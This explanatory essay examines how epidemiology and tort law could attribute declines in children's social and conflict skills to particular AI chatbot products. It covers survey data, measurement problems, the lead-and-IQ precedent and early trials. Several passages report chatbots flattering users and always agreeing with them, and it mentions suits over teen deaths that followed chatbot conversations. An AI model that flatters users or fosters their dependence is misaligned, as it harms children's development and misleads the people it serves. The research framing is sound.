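# Attributing population-level developmental harms to individual AI products

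## What must be shown, and why it is hard

Attributing developmental harm to AI products is a problem for both epidemiology, the study of disease and its causes in populations, and tort law, the part of civil law that decides when someone who injures another must pay. A developmental harm is a loss or delay in abilities that children normally acquire, such as reading emotions, handling conflict and making friends. It is a population-level harm if a group's statistics show a worsening, even when nobody can trace a single case to its cause. Chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, reached a mass public in late 2022, and children quickly began using them. It is still unclear whether chatbots weaken children's social skills and what a court could do about one company's part in any such harm.

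In a hypothetical state, three chatbots compete for young users. Teachers there report that pupils cope worse with disagreement than they used to, and that disputes over group projects now tend to end with someone walking out. Most of the pupils in these reports talk every day to at least one of the chatbots, and some talk to all three.

The teachers' suspicion is reasonable. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a viewpoint article in *JAMA Pediatrics*, lists two relevant risks: AI often agrees with its users, and relationships with it often involve no negotiation or sacrifice. It also lists a benefit, that talking to an AI may make adolescents feel less lonely. The harm could also come through schoolwork. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 studies and found accounts of children who went quiet when classmates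 used AI answers to dismiss them, and of children who began asking the AI questions instead of asking each other.

Still, the teachers' reports establish little on their own. Teachers may remember earlier classes as easier than they were. And if most pupils in the state talk to a chatbot every day, then so will most of any group of pupils one cares to pick, including the ones who argue well. To get from the staff room to a judgment against a company, someone has to answer five questions, in this order:

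1. Is there a harm? Pupils' skills must have declined by some measure better than memory.
2. Can this type of product cause it?
3. How much of the decline does the type of product cause, and how much comes from everything else that changed in those years?
4. How much of the chatbots' part belongs to one of the three products?
5. Who should pay?

Each answer limits the next. If chatbots account for a tenth of the decline, no single chatbot can account for more than a tenth (unless others offset some of its harm). Who should pay is partly a question of law and policy, though, and courts have sometimes decided it without an answer to one of the earlier questions. When nobody could tell which company's drug had injured a patient, some American courts made the producers pay in proportion to their sales. A state can also sue over harm to its public as a whole, as New Mexico did in its case against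 Meta.

### The basic terms

General causation is the question of whether a type of product can cause a type of harm. Good evidence that a year of daily chatbot use leaves some children worse at handling conflict would establish general causation, even if nobody could identify one of those children. Specific causation is the question of whether the product caused the harm in a particular person, such as whether a 13-year-old who now avoids every argument would handle conflict better if she had never used the app.

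Exposure means how much, how long and in what way a child used a product. Two hours of romantic role-play every night and one algebra question a week are very different exposures, but many surveys count both as "chatbot use".

Relative risk is the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. If 12 of every 100 children who use a chatbot daily cannot work through an ordinary disagreement, compared with 10 of every 100 who never use one, the relative risk is 12/10 = 1.2. This figure describes groups, and it reflects an effect of the chatbot only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Even then, on the simplest reading, ten of the twelve would have had the trouble anyway, and the relative risk cannot be used to identify the other two.

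Courts usually have to decide what harmed a particular person, and they have their own tests for this. Under the but-for test, the defendant's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If a boy would have lost his friends anyway because his family moved twice in a year, the chatbot is not a but-for cause. Under the substantial factor test, which California and some other states use, conduct is a cause if it contributed more than trivially to the harm. This test is mainly useful when causes overlap. If each of two chatbots did enough on its own to cause a girl's difficulties, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough, but a jury could find that both were substantial factors. In most other cases the two tests give the same answer.

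### How many minors use chatbots

In a Pew Research Center poll of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily (Faverio and Sidoti, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, 2025). Children start using chatbots well before 13, the minimum age set by the most popular ones. In a March 2026 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot (*AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, 2026). A separate survey by the same group, summarized in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), put the share at 36% among 9-year-olds and 73% among 13-year-olds. In Britain, 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used one, according to a 2025 survey cited in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026).

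Other counts are higher or lower. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Researchers who read usage directly from children's phones, through a parental monitoring app, found that 50.4% of 15- to 17-year-olds and 20.5% of 10- to 12-year-olds used chatbot apps, according to Scimex's *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots*. Phone monitoring misses use on other devices, and in the March survey 44% of the children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet.

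Estimates of exposure to companion chatbots vary far more, mostly because definitions differ. Robb's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* reports that 72% of American teenagers had used an "AI companion" as of spring 2025, 33% used one for social interaction or relationships, and 13% were daily users. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters for personal conversation, which a teenager could take to include ChatGPT as well as specialized apps. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) draws on an online survey from later in 2025 that asked narrower questions. It reports that 16% of teenagers used a chatbot for casual conversation, 12% used one for emotional support or advice, and only 9% used Character.AI, the best-known companion app. A companion chatbot is best understood as any AI product that a firm designs, or a child uses, for ongoing personal conversation,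 friendship or romance. Under that definition, the brand name alone is not enough to determine whether a child has been exposed.

Many children use more than one product. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 92% of teenage chatbot users use ChatGPT, 36% Gemini, 31% Meta AI, 23% Copilot, 14% Character.AI and 5% Claude. Those shares add up to 201%, an average of about two products per user. In *I am here for you* (2025), 94% of the adolescents sampled had used a general chatbot and 58% a companion platform, so at least 52% had used both.

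Phone records suggest less overlap. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) analyzed what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. The average user typed into only 1.29 apps, though one used 15. But the researchers left out chatbots built into other apps, such as Meta's and Snapchat's, so a girl who asks ChatGPT about homework and chats to Meta AI inside Instagram would count as a user of one product. The surveys can overstate overlap, since a teenager who tried Gemini twice may well tick the box for it.

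### Five obstacles

Any effect is likely to be small for most children. Suppose that daily use lowers skill at handling conflict by a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child falls from the 50th percentile to the 46th, a change no parent would notice. Yet the share of children scoring below the old 10th percentile rises from 10% to about 12%. In a state with 100,000 daily users, that means nearly 2,000 more children in difficulty. Even in a clean experiment, researchers would need about 1,570 children in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is more children than in the entire sample of Pew's survey or either of Common Sense Media's.

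Uneven use makes averages even harder to interpret. In the phone study that Scimex describes, most children spent a few minutes a day or less with chatbots, while some spent more than 40 minutes. An average over all users combines many children who barely used the product with a few whom it may have affected a lot.

Children learn to handle conflict over years, so harm to that skill may also take years to appear. A child who was nine when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is only about thirteen now. Long exposure is also rarer than the headline figures suggest. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed teenagers in late 2025 who had all used a chatbot, and only 47% of the Americans had been doing so for a year or more. In Brazil, 46% used one daily, but many had started within the previous six months. A study that finds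 no loss of skill in such children may have been done too early to detect it.

Many other things affect children's social skills over the same years, such as social media, family trouble and the pandemic's school closures, and some of these also push children toward chatbots. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never. The organization warns that a single survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonely, lonely children turn to AI, or something else causes both. Kayla Anderson of the JED Foundation gave NPR the same caution about her own data on distress, and the psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary findings point to influence in both directions. Character.AI use also varies with income. Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of teenagers in households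 with incomes below $75,000 use it, double the share in higher-income households, so simply comparing its users with other teenagers partly measures differences in income.

Teenagers' use of several products at once creates a different problem, because it leaves few people to compare. Pew asked 894 teenage chatbot users about specific chatbots, and 92% used ChatGPT, which leaves about 70 who did not. A researcher studying Character.AI's effect separately from ChatGPT's would have to find subjects among those 70, and most of them probably do not use Character.AI either.

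Finally, the products change every few months but keep the same name. Firms replace the underlying model, add a memory, or loosen or tighten the rules about what the chatbot may discuss. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, and Replika, a rival that markets its chatbot as a friend or partner, had removed explicit content in 2023, as Robb notes. A study that enrolled Character.AI's young users in 2024 and published its results in 2028 would describe a product that the company no longer offers to minors. It could still support a claim for past harm if someone had recorded which version each child used.

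Researchers who study AI risk more broadly have run into similar difficulties. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and concluded that society-wide harms from AI rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate gradually. They list unclear attribution of responsibility and the difficulty of perceiving harm among the factors that contribute to these risks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI develops quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The danger of waiting is considerable when a harm to children develops slowly, because a cohort can finish growing up before the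 data are available.

### Acute and diffuse harm

A death that follows recorded conversations is a different kind of case. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) mentions a Florida mother's suit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and Saha and colleagues cite the suit that a 16-year-old's parents brought against OpenAI in August 2025. Everyone knows who the child was and which product he used, the jury can read the dated messages, and nobody disputes that a death is a harm. The argument is mostly about specific causation, meaning what else was going wrong in the boy's life and whether he would have died anyway. The company may also contest general causation by denying that a chatbot can bring about a suicide at all.

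The pupils in the imagined state have no date of injury and no single conversation to point to. A company may still have their transcripts, but a message in which a chatbot takes a girl's side in a quarrel with her friend looks harmless, even kind, and no single one of ten thousand such messages caused the harm. If chatbots harm children by displacing practice with other children, the most important evidence is the arguments and reconciliations she never had, which left no record. Anyone who wants to prove that harm has to compare groups of children, and so faces all the obstacles above. The acute cases offer little help, because a transcript that convinces a jury about one boy in crisis contains almost no information about how ordinary pupils fare after two years of friendly chat.

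## Defining and measuring the harm

Anyone who wants to prove that pupils' social skills have declined must first choose an outcome to measure. The main candidates are a psychiatric diagnosis, a score on a social skills scale, a result on a behavioral test, and a cost such as school counseling. The choice matters because a child can score lower on a scale without being close to a diagnosis, and a school can spend more on counseling in a year when its pupils' social skills are no worse than before.

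### Diagnoses, tests and costs

Courts accept a diagnosis, such as social anxiety disorder, as an injury more readily than any other outcome. A diagnosis has published criteria and identifies a particular child as ill. But clinicians can diagnose only the children who reach them, so the number of diagnoses rises when a county hires psychologists and falls when the waiting list grows. There is also no diagnosis for a child who has become somewhat worse at making up after a quarrel. Bellinger (2018), in *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*, raises a more basic objection about chemicals that damage the developing brain. If researchers count a loss of health only when a child's IQ falls below 70, they count a drop from 73 to 68 but not a drop from 76 to 71, although both children lost five points.

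Behavioral tests measure what a child can do without relying on her teacher's opinion. The most widely used test of emotion recognition is probably the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Researchers have used it in more than 1,500 studies, but the meaning of its scores is doubtful. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nine sets of results, mostly from adults, with 558 to 9,267 people in each. If all the items drew on a single ability, the answers should follow a certain statistical pattern, but they did not follow it well in any of the nine sets. The correct answers are also disputable. The test's creators chose them and then kept the items on which at least half of 225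 people agreed. In a later study in China, more than 60% of people picked a "wrong" word for one photograph, and the researchers changed the answer key.

The test has versions for children, but *A Comparison of Children's Ability to Read Children's and Adults' Mental States* notes two further criticisms: the faces do not move, and the test does not separate posed emotions from genuine ones. A girl could also correctly identify the emotion in every pair of eyes and still walk out of a group project. In court, a low score would at most be evidence of an impairment.

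A school district can use its counselors' payroll to measure harm in dollars, but this shows a loss to the district, not an injury to any pupil. Spending also depends on budgets, so a district too poor to hire a counselor would seem to have suffered no harm. Economists can instead try to value lost skills by their effect on later earnings, but the results can be odd. *The economic value of childhood socio economic skills* (2026) reports that children with attention problems later do substantially worse in education and work, while a one-standard-deviation increase in conduct problems is associated with earnings about 3.5% higher. If harm were measured by earnings alone, a chatbot that made children more disruptive might appear to have benefited them.

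### Social skills scales

Rating scales are the most practical choice for a whole population. The Social Skills Improvement System (SSIS), which covers ages 3 to 18, has forms for teachers, parents and students. *Using the Social Skills Improvement System (SSiS) Rating Scales to assess social skills in young people with Down syndrome* describes the parent form, on which caregivers rate how often the child showed each of 46 skills in the past two months (never, seldom, often or almost always). The skills fall into seven groups: communication, cooperation, assertion, responsibility, empathy, engagement and self-control. Engagement includes making friends, and self-control includes compromising and responding well to conflict, so the scale covers much of what worries the teachers in the hypothetical state.

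The Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, another common scale, also has parent, teacher and self-report forms. It includes scores for problems with peers and for prosocial behavior, such as sharing and helping.

The reliability of such scales depends on which kind is measured. For the SSIS teacher form, *Examining a Positive Variation of the Good Behavior Game with Head Start Children* reports that the items agree closely with one another (0.96 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect) and that a teacher who rates the same child twice gives similar answers (0.82). Two different raters agree less well (0.68), and parents and teachers can agree far less than that. In a Chinese sample of 1,965 children, *The validity, reliability and normative scores of the parent, teacher and self report versions of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* found parent-teacher correlations of only 0.29 for peer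 problems and 0.27 for prosocial behavior. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in how children behave at home and at school. Adolescents' own answers add another view, but *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* cites earlier work in which students and teachers agreed least about communication and empathy, two of the skills most at issue here.

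Random disagreement between raters averages out in a large group, but it increases the number of children needed to detect an effect. Suppose each child has one rater, and two raters' scores for the same child would correlate at 0.68. A true effect of 0.1 standard deviations then appears as about 0.08, and the experiment that needed 1,570 children in each group now needs about 2,300.

A bias shared by many raters does not average out. *The relation between behavioral problems and social competence*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of about −0.5 between the two when one person reported both, but only −0.18 when a parent reported one and a teacher the other. The same could easily happen in studies of chatbots, where a mother who dislikes her son's app may overstate both his hours on it and his trouble with friends. It would be better to take the hours from his phone and have his friendships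 rated by a teacher who doesn't know how much he uses the app.

### When a lower score is an injury

A loss that scientists recognize may not count as an injury in law. American tort law compensates bodily injury and illness most readily, and it sets extra conditions on claims for emotional harm alone. Exposure to a danger is often not enough to recover damages. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused damages for emotional distress to a railroad worker who had breathed asbestos dust but had no symptoms of disease.

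By that standard, a girl with a diagnosed anxiety disorder has an injury that a jury can recognize, whatever caused it. A boy with no diagnosis whose SSIS score has fallen sharply, and whose teachers can describe the friendships he lost, has an arguable claim, especially if a psychologist testifies that he can no longer function normally at school. A child who has lost 0.1 standard deviations almost certainly has no claim of her own, because nobody could tell that she had lost anything. SSIS scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so her loss is 1.5 points. With a test-retest correlation of 0.82, the typical error in a single child's score is about 6 points.

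Claims of lost IQ points have fared better, and juries in lead paint cases have heard evidence about them, but a blood test can show that lead entered a child's body. Slow social development leaves no comparable physical evidence. A chatbot company would probably argue that being a little worse at compromise is within the normal variation among children, disputing that there was an injury before it disputed the cause.

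### The missing baseline

To show that pupils handle conflict worse in 2026 than in 2021, researchers need scores from similar pupils measured the same way in 2021, which many school systems did not collect. Even reliable 2021 scores would be an incomplete baseline, because pupils' skills might have risen or fallen since then without chatbots. The proper comparison is with how today's pupils would have turned out if chatbots had never arrived.

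The sociologist Douglas Downey was telling his son how poor the younger generation's social skills were when his son asked how he knew. Downey looked for solid evidence and found none, so he and a colleague did a study. *Kids These Days* (Downey and Gibbs, 2020) compared American children who started kindergarten in 1998 with children who started in 2010. Teachers rated 19,150 children in the first group and 13,400 in the second six times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade, according to a summary of the study, *Tech not hurting social skills of 'kids these days'* (2020). The rating items came from an adaptation of the SSIS's predecessor, as described for the later group in *Reciprocal Relations Between Children's Social and Academic Skills Throughout Elementary School* (Caemmerer and Hajovsky, 2022).

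Downey and Gibbs found no decline. Teachers rated the later group's interpersonal skills and self-control about the same as the earlier group's, or slightly higher, and parents' ratings were similar. Children with heavy exposure to screens developed much like children with little, except for a small deficit among those who used gaming and social networking sites many times a day. The later group finished fifth grade in about 2016, so the findings can't be applied to teenagers or chatbots. They are still a good reason to distrust teachers' informal impressions, because many adults had been as sure of a decline as Downey was.

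Newer figures show small declines, in children too young to have used chatbots much. In *COVID-19 Pandemic and the Developmental Health of Kindergarteners*, Perrigo, Morales and colleagues (2025) analyzed teachers' ratings of 475,740 American kindergartners from 2010 to 2023, more than three-quarters of them in California and Texas. On a ten-point scale, average social competence fell from 8.11 in 2010–2015 to 8.05 in 2018–2020 and 8.02 in 2021–2023. The last drop is 0.02 standard deviations, and the researchers warn that it may be an artifact of the huge sample. Scores were already falling before the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT.

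Every three years, Australian teachers rate the development of nearly every child in the first year of full-time school. The share they rated as "developmentally vulnerable" in social competence was 9.5% in 2009, 9.6% in 2021 and 10.7% in 2024, according to the Victorian Government's *Victorian trends from the Australian Early Development Census* (2025). The Mitchell Institute (2025) calls the 2024 figure the highest since the census began. If scores follow a bell curve and every child's score fell by the same amount, a drop of about 0.06 standard deviations would explain the rise since 2021. Few five-year-olds had a chatbot in 2024, so most of the rise must have another cause, which may also be affecting older children.

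The United States may soon have a better baseline. *Happy New Year from the ECLS-K:2024!* (2025) describes a National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) study that is following the kindergarten class of 2023–24, using many of the same questions as the agency used for the two groups Downey and Gibbs compared. NCES plans to return to these children in third grade, in 2027, according to its *Data Information* page. By then some of them will use chatbots regularly, and their kindergarten scores will show how they were doing before they started.

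### Rival explanations

Pandemic schooling is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it could have damaged the same skills in the same way. *Elementary students' social, emotional, and cognitive development during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of North American research, describes teachers who thought that pupils had missed practice at cooperating and compromising, and that masks had kept them from learning to read faces. *The COVID-19 pandemic and social cognitive outcomes in early childhood* found that young children tested after the pandemic did worse at social cognition, which includes understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, than a similar group tested before it. These were different children, so the groups may have differed from the start. The pandemic's effects are also harder to separate from those of chatbots because many of the same children were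 exposed to both. A child who spent the autumn of first grade at home in 2020 is about twelve now, an age at which chatbot use is common.

Smartphones spread earlier than chatbots, so a decline under way by 2018 could be due to phones but not to ChatGPT. After 2022 their effects are harder to separate, since the same children use both, often on the same device. If heavy users of games and social networks are also heavy users of chatbots, the small deficit that Downey and Gibbs found will appear in any simple comparison of chatbot users with other children.

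Teachers' standards may also have changed. A teacher judges a child partly against the rest of the class, so if every pupil gets slightly worse, the ratings may not move at all. That could have hidden a real decline from Downey and Gibbs. Ratings could just as easily fall without a real decline, because a teacher who has read for two years that chatbots harm children may mark down a sulk she would once have ignored. A drift in standards of 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to create or hide an effect of the size in question. Revising a scale can also make scores hard to compare. *The sydney playground project* notes that the SSIS's developers substantially re-normed it when they revised the older scale, so a score of 100 may not mean the same thing on both forms. Researchers could check for drift by having teachers rate the same filmed children every year, since the children's behavior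 on film stays the same.

### Why a small average loss can matter

A loss of 0.1 standard deviations puts about a fifth more children below the old 10th percentile, and the proportional increase is larger further down the scale. On a bell curve, 2.28% of children score more than two standard deviations below the mean. If every child's score drops by 0.1 standard deviations, children who were more than 1.9 below the original mean now fall under that same cutoff, and the share rises to 2.87%, an increase of about a quarter.

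| Effect on 10 million children | Share below the old −2 line | Extra children below it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28% | 0 |
| Every child loses 0.1 standard deviations | 2.87% | about 60,000 |
| One child in ten loses a full standard deviation, the rest nothing | 3.63% | about 136,000 |

The last two rows have the same average loss. The last row assumes the affected children are spread evenly across the scale. If they were mostly confident, popular children, few would fall below the line, and if they were already struggling, many more would. So a court cannot tell from an average effect alone how many children are in serious difficulty.

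*Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards* criticizes a US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee for treating an effect of 0.18 standard deviations on children's behavior as trivial. If children's average IQ fell by the same amount, the share scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3% to 3.4%.

A company could fairly reply that the 60,000 children in the second row were already just above the cut-off and lost no more than anyone else. Bellinger accepts this but argues that, because a cut-off has no special meaning, researchers should add up the losses of all the children, including the great majority in the middle, as he did for lead.

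### Lead and IQ as a precedent

Lead is the best-documented case of a small loss spread over a whole generation. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy, with repeated blood tests and an IQ test, usually at about school age. The analysis adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and the quality of the home environment. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 5.3). A rise from 10 to 20 was associated with a further loss of 1.9 points, so the loss per microgram was greater at lower levels.

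Researchers can multiply a slope like that by a population's exposure to estimate the total loss. Bellinger combined it with a national blood survey and estimated that American children under five had lost nearly 23 million IQ points to lead. There are about 25 million children in that age group, so the average loss is less than one point, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The total is still more than four times his estimate of 5 million points for traumatic brain injury. Nearly half of the loss from lead came from children with very little lead in their blood, because there were so many of them.

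McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the IQ points lost to childhood lead exposure among everyone alive in the United States in 2015. No national blood surveys existed before 1976, so they estimated earlier exposure from the amount of leaded gasoline Americans had burned. They estimated a total loss of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person, and 5.9 per person among those born from 1966 to 1970. The same team later applied the method to mental illness and personality, which are closer to social skills than IQ is (Duke Today, *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health*, 2024).

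Even for lead, the size of the effect is less certain than the totals suggest. Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty*, pooled twelve studies and found a loss of about 2.3 to 2.5 IQ points each time blood lead rises by a factor of 2.7. For a rise from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter, the loss is 3.3 to 3.5 points, a little less than the 2005 figure. But results varied so much across the studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 1.5. They also note that the 2005 analysis contained an error in one group's blood lead values.

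Most of what made these calculations possible for lead is missing for chatbots. A blood test gives a child's lead exposure as one number, and lead is always the same substance, while children use chatbots in very different ways and the products keep changing. Lead does children no good, whereas a chatbot might make one child less lonely and another less willing to compromise, so benefits to some children could hide harm to others in the average. Lost IQ points also appear to be permanent, while a teenager who handles arguments badly may improve with practice. Most importantly, nobody has measured how much harm increases with chatbot use. Multiplying 100,000 daily users by an assumed loss of 0.1 standard deviations gives a total, but that total is only as reliable as the assumed loss.

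Chatbots are in one respect easier to study than lead, which researchers could never give to children, because an experiment can assign some children to use a chatbot for a few weeks and others to go without.

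## Testing whether chatbots affect children's social skills

No published experiment appears to have measured how chatbots affect children's social skills. Most experiments so far enrolled adults and measured loneliness, which is a poor substitute for social skills because a lonely child may still be good at settling arguments. The existing studies can still show whether chatbots change things that might in turn affect social skills, such as time spent with other people.

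### How chatbots could weaken or build skills

The simplest proposal is displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people, so a child gets less practice with them. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes work by Ha and colleagues in which some young participants reported going to a chatbot for reassurance after arguing with a partner, and some reported using AI for homework help instead of contacting a classmate. If displacement is the main mechanism, the harm should depend more on what the chatbot replaces than on what it says. A child who gives up an hour of television would lose no practice with people, but one who stops calling classmates could, even if she uses the chatbot only for algebra.

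A chatbot could also harm children's social skills by being too agreeable. Children learn to compromise partly because their friends refuse things and demand their turn. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* argues that current companion chatbots give flattering, conflict-free feedback, and that adolescents who rely on them exclusively for a long time may come to expect the same from people. If so, skill at handling conflict should suffer more than skill at reading emotions, and a chatbot that sometimes disagreed should do less harm than a flattering one used for the same number of hours.

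Emotional dependence would probably affect fewer children, but more severely. A dependent child is distressed when she cannot reach the chatbot and turns to it before anyone else. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the researcher Yutong Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" that relieves loneliness only briefly. If the harm comes mainly from dependence, researchers should find most of it among a few attached users.

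Chatbots might instead help some children. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* lists rehearsing difficult conversations as one way adolescents use them, and a shy or autistic child can rehearse with a chatbot without anyone laughing at her. If this practice helps, the children who struggle most socially should gain most, and their gains should carry over to conversations with people, since getting better only at talking to a chatbot is not a gain in social skill.

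### Experiments with adults

A team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the largest of the trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults with an average age of 40 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

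The first version of the paper reported small differences between these conditions, but in a later version Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the conditions. People who chose to chat for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had started. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so people who were having a bad month may have chatted more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how using one compares with not using one.

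*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include a group without a chatbot. It randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes the results for the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with people. The word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. But a trial this size could easily miss a small effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is four times the loss of 0.1 assumed in the earlier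 examples.

The best evidence for displacement comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Some wrote that they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Most participants (84.4%) used AI most often for productivity, so a chatbot may displace human contact even when people don't treat it as a friend.

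However, the participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who had gone without it for two weeks may have felt they ought to report a fuller social life. The reduction in loneliness also lasted for at least two weeks after they went back to AI, which displacement alone would not predict unless they had kept some of their new habits.

Experiments on flattery come closest to testing the skill that the teachers in the hypothetical state are worried about. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes findings that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. This supports the idea that an agreeable partner teaches bad habits, but a change in attitude just after one conversation does not show a lasting loss of skill.

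### Studies that followed people over time

Nagata and colleagues call the long-term evidence on adolescents' mood and anxiety "especially limited" and describe only one such study. For *AI Technology panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. Adolescents who were more depressed in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn, by about 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation of depression. Anxiety in spring also predicted dependence in autumn, but slightly less strongly. Dependence in spring did not predict depression or anxiety in autumn.

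A chatbot company could cite this study as evidence that distress leads to heavy AI use and not the reverse. That would be a weak defense, because the study didn't measure social skills and lasted only about half a year. ChatGPT came out only near the end of the year of the study, so most of the "AI" these adolescents used must have been voice assistants such as Siri and simpler chatbots.

Studies of adults have used newer products. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, and those who increased such use later felt more isolated. With a broader measure of social connection, weak connection still predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted weaker connection.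 Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, notes that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn rightly urge caution, since they measured isolation with a single question.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, each standard deviation of engagement with chatbots was associated with 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with others in person. The study measured time with others only in that survey, so it could not show whether that time had fallen before or after people became engaged with the chatbot. Engagement in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second.

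Another study came a little closer to social skills by measuring anxiety about social interaction. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed the same students three times. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were more anxious about social interaction at the next survey, by about 0.16 standard deviations. But when the analysis accounted for that anxiety, feeling more supported predicted less loneliness. If chatbots contributed to the anxiety, a study that measured only loneliness could have missed the increase. It is also possible that students who were already anxious were more likely to seek support from chatbots.

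### Studies of children

At Uppsala University in Sweden, Astor, Gredebäck and colleagues let children aged six and eight choose, for each of 21 questions, whether to ask a parent in a nearby room or ChatGPT, which answered aloud. According to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), the children chose ChatGPT more often than the parent for questions about other people's moods and motives. The finding suggests that displacement could start early. But the study measured whom the children asked, not how their social skills changed, and a child who gets a sensible answer from ChatGPT might understand her friends better afterwards.

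Saha and colleagues reviewed classroom studies in which students who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion and said that the AI gave answers instead of collaborating. Quieter students asked their teachers even fewer questions. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a survey of adolescents who used Snapchat's chatbot, measured only how they felt after chatting. Nagata and colleagues mention one study in which children who used generative AI had more problems with aggression and attention, but it measured them only once.

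The evidence on AI toys for preschoolers is even thinner. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* notes that children often attribute intentions and human qualities to voice assistants, and argues that newer chatbots may strengthen this tendency. This is a reason to study talking toys, but it doesn't show whether a four-year-old who has one plays less well with other children.

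Researchers have measured social skills directly in trials of AI designed to teach them. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomized trials, reports gains for autistic children and for people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Voss and colleagues found that a wearable device that gave autistic children feedback during social encounters improved their scores on a standard scale of everyday social behavior. In Panda and colleagues' trial of a mobile app, 75% of parents reported gains in their child's social abilities, though parents who know their child has used a training app may look harder for progress.

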